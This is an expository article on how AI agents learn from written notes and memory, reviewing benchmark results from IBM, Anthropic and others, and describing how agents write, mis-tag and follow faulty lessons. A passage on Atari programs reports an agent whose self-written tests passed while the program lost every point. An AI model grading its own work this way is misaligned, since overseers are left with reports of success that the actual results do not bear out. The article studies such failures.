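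Here r is the agent's score. A task that is easy for the agent raises its scores both with and without memory, so the effect cancels out. To average over different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the mean gain by the room for improvement, which is the maximum score minus the mean score without memory. An agent that goes from 80 out of 100 without memory to 90 with it has a normalised gain of 50%.

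The subtraction measures the effect of memory only if nothing else about the agent changes. Jayaram and colleagues nearly published a misleading result because of this. They compared IBM's memory software with ACE, the playbook method, on the simulated apps of AppWorld, using the same base model (DeepSeek-V3.2). IBM's agent completed 89.3% of the tasks and ACE's completed 80.4%, so IBM's software looked clearly better until they checked the baselines.

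| Agent | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Tokens per task, without and with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's | 79.8% | 89.3% | 9.5 points | 148,000 → 263,000 |
| ACE's | 72.0% | 80.4% | 8.4 points | 221,000 → 634,000 |

ACE's agent used a different prompt, with a slot for the playbook and a longer set of worked examples, and it did worse than IBM's even before either had any memory. Most of IBM's nine-point lead came from this difference. Normalising the scores does not solve the problem, because it widens the gap again, to 47% for IBM and 30% for ACE. A fair comparison must keep the harness the same and change only the memory. IBM's real advantage was that its agent used about 40% as many tokens as ACE's.

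Gain can also make an agent that starts badly look better than it is. Asawa and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a notepad. Its normalised gain was a respectable 18.2%, but its final scores were barely better than those of GPT-5.4 with no memory, which means much of the gain only made up for a poor start. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026), Asawa recommended looking at score, gain and cost together instead of combining them into a single number.

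Chance also affects the results, even though Jayaram and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero and fixed the random seed. Between identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 test tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, while the total number of passes hardly changed. They now treat any difference of less than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise.

That threshold is probably too low. If each of the 32 tasks was equally likely to change in either direction, independently of the others, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of √32, or nearly six tasks. Gaps of five tasks would be common, and a gap of about eleven or more would occur roughly one time in twenty.

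### IBM's results on AppWorld

Jayaram and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on AppWorld's practice tasks and kept all 147 trajectories. AppWorld's tests determined whether each run counted as a success. The model then extracted one to three short lessons from each trajectory, which produced 290 lessons, 228 of them from successful runs.

The software then grouped similar lessons, and the model merged two only if following one amounted to following the other. This left 191 guidelines, each with a count of the lessons merged into it. The count shows only how often a lesson came up, and one guideline with a high count turned out to be faulty. The same model did the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, without help from a stronger model.

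On 168 new tasks, the agent completed 79.8% without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191 guidelines. That is a gain of 16 tasks, well beyond what noise would explain, even by the stricter calculation. The share of scenarios (groups of similar tasks) in which it passed every task rose from 64.3% to 80.4%. The result on a harder set of 417 tasks is even more convincing, because completion rose from 60.4% to 72.9%, a gain of about 52 tasks.

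Other models benefited by very different amounts. Each wrote its own guidelines.

| Model | Without memory | With all its guidelines | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207 guidelines) | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | Not tested | 94.6% (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | The same |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | The same |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | The same |
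| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |

Jayaram and colleagues had no spare tasks for choosing among settings, so they picked the settings that scored best on the test itself. The scores in the last column are therefore somewhat optimistic. The scores in the column for all guidelines are more reliable because they had decided to use all guidelines before running any tests.

They conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. The main evidence is that gpt-oss-120b, a relatively weak open-weight model from OpenAI, did better with about 29 guidelines, some of them chosen to suit the task, than with all 199. But the difference is seven tasks, and it comes from one model and the best of four settings. Even with all the guidelines in its context, gpt-oss-120b gained 11.3 points, more than DeepSeek did, so it could still make good use of the long list. The stronger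 argument for selecting guidelines is that it saves tokens. With selected guidelines, gpt-oss-120b used about 116,000 tokens per task, compared with 166,000 with the full set and 110,000 without memory.

The choice of guidelines may matter less than expected. The software picked some of them based on how similar their original task was to the new one, but this similarity did not predict which tasks improved. Similarity averaged 0.463 for tasks that got better and 0.468 for tasks that got worse.

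### The loss from a tidy checklist

The first version of IBM's software asked the model for a small set of highly relevant guidelines, and the model wrote twelve. Jayaram and colleagues thought these guidelines read well, but using them raised DeepSeek's completion rate by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. Sets of 19 and 47 guidelines produced gains between those two figures.

Of the 191 guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson. A summariser tends to drop such lessons because each problem occurred only once, but together they seem to account for much of the benefit. Jayaram and colleagues describe the gap between 12 and 191 guidelines as well above noise. At eleven tasks, the gap is closer to borderline, though the steady rise through the intermediate sets makes chance less likely. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points from 12 guidelines, so a short list can help a strong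 model. Nobody tested Opus with a full set to see what the short list had left out.

Veteran employees know many things of this kind. A clerk who had dealt only once with a supplier that changed its bank details halfway through an invoice would still remember it years later, but an induction manual would probably leave it out.

Keeping everything costs money, since the full set raised DeepSeek's token use by 78%. A set of 47 guidelines, each based on at least two lessons, raised it by 27% and still gave a gain of 5.9 points. The full set's few extra points are worth the additional tokens when mistakes are expensive, as a duplicate insurance payment would be.

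### Smaller effects in IBM's own assistant

IBM has a commercial interest in agent memory because it builds its open-source memory library into its products, including CUGA, an assistant made up of several agents. A first trial of memory in CUGA, on 50 tasks, found no significant effect. However, a bug discovered later had prevented the software from saving new lessons, so the trial had not really tested memory.

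Jayaram and colleagues repaired the bug and tried again with GPT-4.1, averaging over three trials. On AppWorld, completion rose from 71.0% to 72.4%. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.8%. Each gain is about two tasks per trial, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Memory raised completion on AppWorld from 87.8% to 93.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer open-weight model, and both runs with memory beat both runs without it. The agent used 36% more tokens with memory. Completion reached only 88.4% when the agent had a selection of 29 guidelines, so this model, like DeepSeek, needed the long list. Jayaram and colleagues show that memory works in the product, but the size of the benefit depends on which model a customer runs.

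### Anthropic's database test

None of the models in IBM's study is among the strongest at the end of 2026. Anthropic, which sells models and a memory service for agents, tested newer models in November 2026 on a task that Asawa and colleagues designed for Continual Learning Bench. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column that marks verified purchases is named "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused.

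An agent that has worked out the abbreviations and units can answer later questions with fewer queries. According to 机器之心, Anthropic started every question in a new session, told Claude the correct answer afterwards, and let it write notes for the next one. Only the folder of notes carried over. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* gives the average rewards:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
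|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

If Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly, its improvement would be a drop from about five queries per question to about two and a half. The newer models gained less than Opus 5 because they started from a higher baseline and finished at about the same level. They may be able to work out more on their own, or scores near 0.84 may leave little to gain, since even an agent with perfect notes has to query the database.

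Older models made poorer use of the same folder. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 scattered unverified guesses over many files, while Opus 4.7 kept its notes in one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to respond to a wrong answer by forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing it, and saving the result as a rule, along with how it had verified the rule.

Sonnet 4.6 also read its notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten without a reminder. With instructions to read its notes and test its guesses, Sonnet 4.6 raised its score from 0.364 to 0.641, according to Lorica. Stronger models did not need such detailed rules, and some rules harmed them. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when Anthropic told them to record only their failures.

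This setting favours notes because all the questions concern one database and the agent learns the right answer after each attempt, which few office workers do. But the benefit isn't limited to Anthropic's models. *SCLATE* (2026) reports tests of ten models over 346 rounds of work, in which every model scored higher with each form of memory than in the same harness without memory. Adding a separate memory system to the harness's own notes helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

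### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Employees gradually take on new duties while still doing the old ones. Researchers use "plasticity" for an agent's ability to pick up new information and "stability" for its ability to keep using what it learned earlier. Asawa and colleagues measured the two separately by changing the conditions partway through each series of tasks. They measured stability by the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on, and plasticity by the gain on later tasks under the new conditions.

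Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and models that kept their whole history in context adapted faster. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability, so most of its benefit came from seeing the same kind of task repeatedly.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCL* that many tests cannot detect such differences because their tasks are largely unrelated. They designed series of coding, research and reasoning tasks so that solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks would help with later ones, and compared these with ordinary series. On the designed series, memory systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new things. On the ordinary series, and on tasks held back for testing, gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agent perform worse.

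A real job probably lies somewhere between the two kinds of series. An accounts department's invoices have a lot in common, but nobody arranges them so that each day's work prepares the clerk for the next. Results from designed series therefore probably overstate how much notes would help in an ordinary office. The same is probably true of results from CL-Bench, which also builds in a hidden pattern for the agent to find.

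An agent's notes can make it perform worse if it applies a lesson to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repaired code in several recurring families of tasks. Restricting each lesson to the family it came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further series with tasks in random order, the agent with restricted memory scored on average 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory. Each new lesson had passed an execution test before the agent could use it, so testing lessons individually did not prevent this interference.

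### Distilled notes and raw logs

Writing down lessons takes effort and loses detail, so some developers prefer to let the agent search its old records. The evidence for this approach is mixed, and most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports no benefit at all from letting coding agents search transcripts of past sessions when they have other forms of context. The author's company, Nori, sells tools for agents and had built an entire product on the opposite assumption, which makes the admission more credible. Its agents already write detailed documentation and explanations for every change to the code. Searching the transcripts mostly turned up what they had already written down, mixed with material they had sensibly left out.

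Nori also has agents review each week's work and propose updates to their shared instructions, but its staff accept fewer than 20% of the proposals. theahura concludes that the rest would have made the model worse, though some may have been redundant or harmless. The post also doesn't give scores or the number of test tasks. Its main finding is still plausible, but it is not evidence against written memory in general, because the documentation that made the transcripts redundant is itself written memory.

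Kumar (2026) favours raw logs in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*. He reports that an agent that can search and run database queries on its own event log matches or beats specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. With strong models, he found that dreaming added nothing to the logs. He attributes this to the agent being able to decide what matters in the full log once it has the question, whereas a memory system has to select information in advance. Kumar was writing for Hatchery, a vendor that proposes its own memory design based on such logs.

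Asawa and colleagues point out that established memory benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can recall earlier text or answer questions about it. A complete log suits that task, but doing a job better is different, because an agent about to submit a claim in the wrong format may not realise there is anything to look up.

Asawa and colleagues did measure improvement at work, and their results partly support Kumar. Across six kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. With a notepad, the same model gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, at an average cost of $18.40 per series of tasks, and 8.6% with ACE, at $62.80. Mem0's commercial memory system had about the same gain (20.2%) and cost ($18.30) as the full history, but its final scores were somewhat lower.

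But each series had only tens of tasks, so most of the history fit into the context. Years of office work would not fit, and the agent would have to search the log or rely on a summary. Summarizing can lower performance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports losses of 17 to 38 points when a model consolidated its lessons batch by batch, as a working agent would.

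Anthropic compared search with a wiki, its name for linked reference pages like those Claude built from Stainless's files. The results suggest that summaries help most when agents can also search the records. According to 机器之心, answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the marking criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128, still below the 53% for search alone. Combining the two raised the score to 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

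Building the wiki also uses tokens. If each of the 128 sessions used a million, the wiki would save as many tokens as it took to build only after 6,400 questions. A firm whose agents consult the pages all day might reach that number quickly, but for an archive that people seldom use, search alone would use fewer tokens.

The wiki's advantage was larger on 24 questions about company mergers, where it met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for search. More than half of these questions required information from several files. On another task, Claude turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times as long as the originals, so it didn't reduce the amount of reading. Instructions also mattered. When several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table, they overwrote each other's work, so the legal brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. After Anthropic had Claude revise the instructions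 so that each contract got its own page, the brief covered all 57, according to 杨.

These are small tests by a company that sells dreaming as a feature. They start from files that other people wrote, so they measure how well an agent organises an archive, not how much it learns from doing the work. They are reasonable evidence for keeping both the pages and the originals when the aim is to replace a veteran's knowledge of a firm's documents. Anthropic itself does not expect memory to entirely replace searching the original sessions.

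### The tasks that benefit

Jayaram and colleagues read hundreds of trajectories and found that agents rarely failed for lack of knowledge. An agent would know how to request a list of payments but stop after the first page, or know that the user had contacts but pick the wrong one. Such slips recur and have a simple remedy, so a note can prevent them. AppWorld's difficulty ratings show where the guidelines helped, using the best setting for each model:

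| Model and task set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, normal set | 93.0% → 94.7% | 81.2% → 97.9% | 66.7% → 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, normal set | 66.7% → 82.5% | 35.4% → 56.2% | 19.1% → 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harder set | 73.6% → 95.8% | 72.0% → 78.0% | 73.3% → 83.1% |

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that memory turns near-misses into successes but does not help with tasks beyond the model's ability. DeepSeek's results fit this well, since it had little left to gain on easy tasks and gained most on medium ones, many of which it had almost completed before. Opus gained most on the easy tasks, so a task's difficulty rating matters less than whether the model was already close to completing it.

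On hard tasks, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose by nearly 13 points, so they go a little too far when they also describe these tasks as a ceiling for the model. But the share of hard scenarios in which it passed every version of the task rose only from 4.8% to 9.5%, and an employer would want that kind of consistency before leaving an agent to work alone.

Continual Learning Bench shows a clearer limit. In one task, agents had to forecast disease outbreaks from a series of studies that shared a hidden pattern. Experts had confirmed that the pattern was learnable, but none of the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested found it, apparently because misleading correlations led them astray. The agents' records of earlier studies were therefore almost useless. On the database task, where an agent could discover a column's meaning with a few queries, Claude Code achieved a normalised gain of 43.6%.

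An office agent should benefit most from notes about tasks it can almost do already, such as filing an expense claim that fails only because the receipt is in the wrong format. If the agent cannot reconcile a complicated set of accounts at all, its notes will describe many failed attempts but probably not a method that works.

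## How to tell a helpful lesson from a harmful one

The fourth premise is that an agent's lessons are right, or that someone finds the errors. Errors are hard to find because an agent sees what happened when it followed a lesson, but not what would have happened without it. Suppose a note tells an expenses assistant to attach a cover letter to every claim, and the finance department approves 95% of claims whether or not they have one. After a hundred claims with the letter, about 95 will have been approved, though the letter made no difference. The record would look the same if the letter had annoyed the approvers and lowered the approval rate from 98% to 95%.

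### Superstitious learning

Organisations make the same mistake, which Levitt and March (1988) call superstitious learning in *Organizational Learning*. People feel sure they have learned something, but they are wrong about which actions led to which outcomes. In very good times almost any routine is followed by success, so a firm becomes attached to whatever it did early on. When times are very bad, the firm keeps changing its routines but can't find one that works. An agent that nearly always completes its tasks is like a firm in very good times, because its successes will seem to support any note it follows.

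More experience does not necessarily help. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of American bank mergers, found that the more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next one tended to perform. This relationship grew stronger as managers gained experience. It was weaker where they had systematically codified their knowledge, which is a point in favour of writing things down.

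A single unlucky result can also produce a bad lesson. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, invented 256 recurring office tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. The log showed that one tool had worked in 80–93% of several hundred past runs and the other in 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from this run, using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model was given the full log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

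Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 noted that the tool should fail about once in eight runs anyway. Some of the other models' choices were defensible, because the log left open whether failures were independent, and a recent failure could therefore mean the tool was now broken. The lesson increased worse choices by 18 percentage points in those cases, but by only 4 points when the log ruled this out.

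When Nakayashiki told the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when successes and failures shared one instruction that let the model write that nothing needed to change. Lucky successes of the worse tool did almost no damage in this experiment, but the reader could always check the log, and few offices keep success rates for every habit a note might recommend.

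*Hippo* (2026) tries to filter out luck before the agent writes a lesson. The agent attempts the same task several times with the same notes and reflects only on attempts that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons.

### Three playbooks from one procedure

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the playbooks that agents write are reliable. They used ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with three open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. The benchmarks were AppWorld, the household tasks of AlfWorld, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a described product. On AppWorld, they gave ACE's reflector (the model that diagnoses each run) either just the task's pass-or-fail result or the result of each individual test. This gave 11 combinations for ACE and 8 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. For each combination, they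 built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders.

With Qwen3.8-27B and individual test results, the agent scored 78.4 on AppWorld with no playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks. Only the order of the tasks and the randomness of the model's output differed between the three. An agent with only one of these playbooks could not tell whether it was helpful or harmful.

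Retesting the same playbook changed its score by at most 5 points, so Pham and colleagues count a playbook as harmful if an agent scores more than 5 points lower with it than without it. Of the first playbooks that ACE built in its 11 combinations, five helped, two made little difference and four did harm. One playbook raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on AlfWorld from 74.9 to 97.5, while another cut its score on AppWorld from 78.4 to 8.7. Dynamic Cheatsheet was also unstable, with one playbook raising the 9B model's WebShop score by 13.2 points and another lowering it by 14.0.

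These results are much worse than those Zhang and colleagues and IBM got with ACE. Both groups used DeepSeek models, whereas Pham and colleagues used smaller models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Pham and colleagues repeated one case with reasoning on, the playbook still lowered the score from 46.3 to 26.4. Nobody has run the same test on the strongest models, so harmful playbooks may be rarer there. But a good score from one playbook is weak evidence about the next one the same system writes.

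### The rule about always giving an answer

One of the harmful rules, which came from Qwen3.8-27B's work on AppWorld, was to always pass a concrete, non-empty answer to `complete_task`, the function the agent calls to end every task. An answer is needed when the user asks a question, such as how much money they sent to roommates. But if the user asks the agent to send the money, no answer is needed, and an agent that passes one anyway can fail the test that compares answers.

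ACE's reflector tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. With a block of such rules in its context, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without the block. So the agent already tended to answer when no answer was expected, and the playbook made this worse. Jayaram and colleagues noticed the same tendency in IBM's agents.

The wrong tags are understandable. Every run ends with this call, so the rule could be tagged each time. The reflector had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, and filling in an answer looks conscientious. In this version, the reflector was told only that a task had failed, and it had to guess what the checker tested when it wrote rules. When it was given the individual test results, it wrote no rule of this kind. Better feedback therefore removes some errors, but the playbooks that scored 58.9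 and 30.0 came from the version with better feedback.

The tags were not much better elsewhere. Over 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between a group's helpful tags and its measured effect was only 0.21, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The first playbook was harmful in four combinations, and keeping only the lessons with the best tags left it harmful in three of them. Oddly, the smallest model tagged most of its harmful rules correctly, but this did not help the agent because ACE never removes a lesson.

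### Why counting successes is not enough

A developer could count outcomes instead of relying on the model's assessment of a note. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score called Memory Worth, which is the share of runs retrieving a note that succeeded. It is much like the reliability formula of Wu and colleagues. In a simulation that retrieved notes at random, the score's rank correlation with the notes' true usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 tasks.

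Real systems don't retrieve notes at random. One note might come up only on difficult reconciliations and raise the success rate from 20% to 40%, while another comes up only on easy ones and makes no difference, because the agent already succeeds 90% of the time. The useful note would then score 0.4 and the useless one 0.9. When Simsek added differences in difficulty to the simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so the score tended to rank useful notes lower. Looking only at the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, which is still poor. A useless note can also score well because the software keeps retrieving it with a useful one. Simsek acknowledges that Memory Worth measures association, not cause, and suggests human review or other controls before anyone acts on it.

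### Leaving lessons out at random

Medical researchers test whether a drug helps or harms patients by giving it to a random half of them. Pham and colleagues test lessons the same way, with a five-step method they call Randomized Block Curation.

1. Software sorts the playbook's lessons into eight blocks by similarity of meaning, so that a block holds lessons on one topic.
2. The agent works through practice tasks. Before each run, the software flips a virtual coin for each block to decide whether the agent gets to read it.
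3. The software estimates the effect of each block by comparing the runs that included it with the runs that did not.
4. It keeps the blocks with a positive effect, starting with the best, until they fill 40% of the original playbook's length. If no block has a positive effect, it keeps nothing.
5. It does all this for three playbooks, then tests seven candidates in fresh practice runs: the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones, and no playbook. Later runs read whichever scores best.

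The effect of block j is defined as

θⱼ = E[V(T ∪ {j}) − V(T)]

where T is a set of the other blocks, V(T) is the agent's average success when it reads that set, and E is the average over every possible T. In words, it is how much the block adds on average, given all the company it might keep. Trying every set would take a great many runs. But the coin flips have nothing to do with the difficulty of the task or with the other blocks, so a simple difference estimates the same quantity:

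θⱼ ≈ (mean success of runs with block j) − (mean success of runs without it)

The actual calculation is a regression that also adjusts for how hard each task is.

Here is a made-up example with two blocks and 400 practice runs, 100 for each combination. Block A holds rules about giving answers, and block B holds rules about reading every page of a list.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 successes | 70 successes |
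| With A | 20 successes | 40 successes |

The agent succeeded in 60 of the 200 runs with A (30%) and 120 of the 200 without it (60%), so the effect of A is −30 percentage points. For B, the rates are 55% with and 35% without, an effect of +20 points. The method would keep B and drop A, which raises success to 70%. An agent that always read the whole playbook would succeed 40% of the time and could not tell that half its notes were good.

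In the real experiment, the agent succeeded in 25.0% of the practice runs that included the block with the always-answer rule, and in 53.9% of the others. Adjusted for task difficulty, the block's estimated effect was −31.8 points. Its 14 lessons had a total of 457 "helpful" tags and 10 "harmful" tags.

Every run provides evidence about all eight blocks, so removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision. But the method cannot measure single lessons. Pham and colleagues used 684 practice runs per playbook on AppWorld, which by their formula gives a standard error of up to 3.8 points. If a lesson changes success by one point, the agent might need 40,000 runs before that effect is twice the standard error.

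Blocks can also depend on each other. If a block adds 10 points only when another is present, its estimated effect is 5. Some lessons may be useful only together, which is one reason to include the whole playbooks among the final candidates.

### What the experiment gained and what it cost

Pham and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, using scores from 0 to 100:

| What the agent read | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Both |
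|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| The part that the system itself rated best | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Randomized Block Curation | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Most of the gain comes from building three playbooks, testing them and using none if none helps enough. This method is simpler than randomising blocks and raises the average score from 55.5 to 66.4. Sorting the lessons inside the playbooks adds only half a point, but it matters more as playbooks get longer. When ACE kept learning from the same tasks for up to ten rounds, its whole playbooks averaged 46.6 in the AppWorld case with individual test results. The score without a playbook was 78.4, and none of the three playbooks beat it by enough, so the simpler method used none. Randomized Block Curation kept the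 useful parts and scored 84.9 with 31% of the text.

The final test does not always pick the best candidate. In the case with the always-answer rule, the three shortened playbooks scored 81.0, 70.2 and 77.6 on the evaluation tasks. Based on the practice runs, the method chose the third, which left the agent 0.8 points worse off than with no playbook. With ACE, the method never fell further below the no-memory baseline. With Dynamic Cheatsheet and Gemma, it scored 7.1 points below the baseline on AppWorld. Pham and colleagues attribute this largely to the practice tasks, which came from a different part of the benchmark than the evaluation tasks.

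The full procedure took about 4,600 runs on AppWorld, including those that built the playbooks. It used an average of 1.16 billion tokens across the ACE combinations, five times as many as building a single playbook. The shorter playbooks then saved about 74,000 tokens per task compared with whole ones, so the savings would make up for the extra tokens after about 12,600 tasks. A company that processes invoices all day could reach that number, but a small office probably would not.

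Finding suitable practice tasks is a harder condition to meet. The agent must be able to repeat them safely, they must resemble its real work, and somebody must know whether each attempt succeeded. Pham and colleagues had a model judge attempts on AppWorld instead of using known outcomes. Every version failed in the two cases they report, even when the judge was a different model. ReasoningBank worked with an imperfect judge, and the kind of error may explain the difference. Random mistakes cancel out over many runs. But if the judge shares the agent's bias toward ending every task with an answer, it will make the same mistake each time, and the experiment will confirm the bad rule.

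Expense claims meet these conditions fairly well, since a firm can replay last year's claims in a test system and compare the results with the ledger, but advice on handling an angry supplier does not. Pham and colleagues also studied playbooks that stay fixed once finished, whereas an agent at work would keep adding to its notes.

### A rule that many runs agreed on

A lesson seems safe to trust if many runs arrive at it independently. Jayaram and colleagues expected this to be true of the guidelines that IBM's software had merged from many separate lessons.

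One such guideline, for lists that an app returns in pages, was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the default was 5. When the first page came back with 5 items, the agent concluded that the list had ended and missed the rest. It failed a task that it had passed without memory.

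Someone at IBM rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty, which works whatever the default is. The agent then passed the task, and its success rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The difference is about four tasks, which could be noise by IBM's own standard, but the logical flaw in the old rule is clear without statistics.

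The runs agreed because they were not really independent. The same model had done every task and written every lesson, so a false assumption about page limits could recur across runs. Levitt and March warn that organisations that pool their experience tend to overestimate how much evidence they have, and that part of what each learns from the others repeats what it already knew. Jayaram and colleagues now say they would not run a memory system unattended without some signal of whether its lessons are correct or at least recent.

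Randomized Block Curation could easily miss this error. A block of twenty lessons about lists might help overall despite containing one faulty rule, and the method would then keep the whole block.

### Other ways to check

Most developers will want a method that doesn't require thousands of practice runs. The simplest precaution is to judge each run with a check outside the model, as IBM did with AppWorld's tests. This keeps failed runs from being counted as successes, though it cannot show which of the agent's choices caused the result.

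In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play Atari games, along with tests to check each new version. GPT-5.5's Pong program finished with a perfect score on its own tests but scored −21 in the actual game, losing every point. The agent need not have cheated, because a model that misunderstands the game will write tests with the same misunderstanding. Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test that compared each new version with the old one and told the agent only whether the new version had passed. On Breakout, this improved the final score of all six models, although results varied widely between repetitions. The study tested programs rather than written lessons, but an agent that grades its own playbook has the same conflict of interest.

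*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes a system that starts with empty notes, rewrites them, and adopts a new version only if it does better on a separate set of tasks. On WebShop every rewrite did worse, so the system kept none of them and scored 0.437, about the same as an agent without memory (0.429). Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no such test, scored 0.136. However, Dynamic Cheatsheet improved the average WebShop score of all three models in the experiments of Pham and colleagues, so its low score here may be another case of a playbook that turned out badly by chance.

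Nguyen and colleagues also ran their system without the test. On AlfWorld, the notes it then chose gave a perfect score on the tasks it had learned from but only 66.7% on new ones, which they call severe overfitting. The system's score on new tasks was almost the same with the test, at 67.3%, and was 63.6% with no notes. In this case the test did little to improve the agent's work and mainly helped the developers avoid being misled by the perfect score.

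This kind of test needs enough tasks to distinguish a lesson's effect from chance. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used between 10 and 14, and two runs with the same memory could differ by 11 or 12 points. The test rejected two updates that seemed to lower the score by 10.4 and 6.2 points, but neither did any harm on a separate set of tasks. A team with a dozen test cases will throw away some good lessons, though that usually does less harm than keeping a bad one.

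In a large store, there may also be notes that the software never retrieves, and a test of the whole store cannot assess them. Deleting such a note changes nothing, so it looks useless even if the agent needed it. Behnam and Wang (2026) found in *Causal Memory Policy* that the software never retrieved 54% of the necessary notes in one benchmark of questions about long conversations and 67% in another. They reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen notes so that each note can be tested. Given one necessary and one unnecessary note, their method rated the necessary one higher 66% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that randomised only what was in the store and 50% for guessing. They also found that a note's value on past questions did not predict its value on new ones, so even fair test results are a poor basis for deciding which notes to delete.

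People can also review lessons, as IBM did to repair the pagination rule. That repair began with a comparison, since the agent had passed the task before it had any memory. Reading a lesson without such a comparison is less reliable. The staff at Nori reject most of the instructions their agents propose, but they have not published a test of whether they accept the right ones. A reviewer would probably have approved the always-answer rule, which sounds careful, unless they knew how AppWorld checks answers. People review best when they know the facts behind a note. For example, an accountant who knows that the bank stops accepting payments at four can correct a note that says six, with no need for a practice run.

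## How a mistaken lesson persists and spreads across many agents

Suppose nobody corrects the note that the bank accepts payments until six. An agent sends a payment at five, the bank's system takes the file without an error message, and the money leaves the next morning. The harness logs a successful run. When the supplier complains, the agent checks its notes, sees that it paid before six, and writes a new lesson that this supplier is slow to register payments. Its memory now contains two false statements, and the second will remain even if an accountant later corrects the first.

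The fourth premise allows for wrong lessons as long as someone finds them. The harm a wrong lesson does depends on how long it takes to find and how many agents read it in the meantime.

### Errors that confirm themselves

Claude made an error of this kind while playing *Pokémon Red*. The player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east, and a one-way drop near the western entrance leads back to the road the player came from. Claude used a building west of the mountain as a landmark but noted that it was to the east. According to 机器之心, Claude walked out of the building, announced that the mountain was behind it, and added a note that this part of the game was finished. Then it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west and had been on the right side all along. It had taken evidence against its note as support for it.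 Claude fell three times, retreated to an earlier city and never reached the next one in that run.

A clerk who guesses at a cutoff time may remember guessing. On its next run, an agent has only the sentence in its file, and it can't tell whether it checked the time or guessed unless the note records where the time came from.

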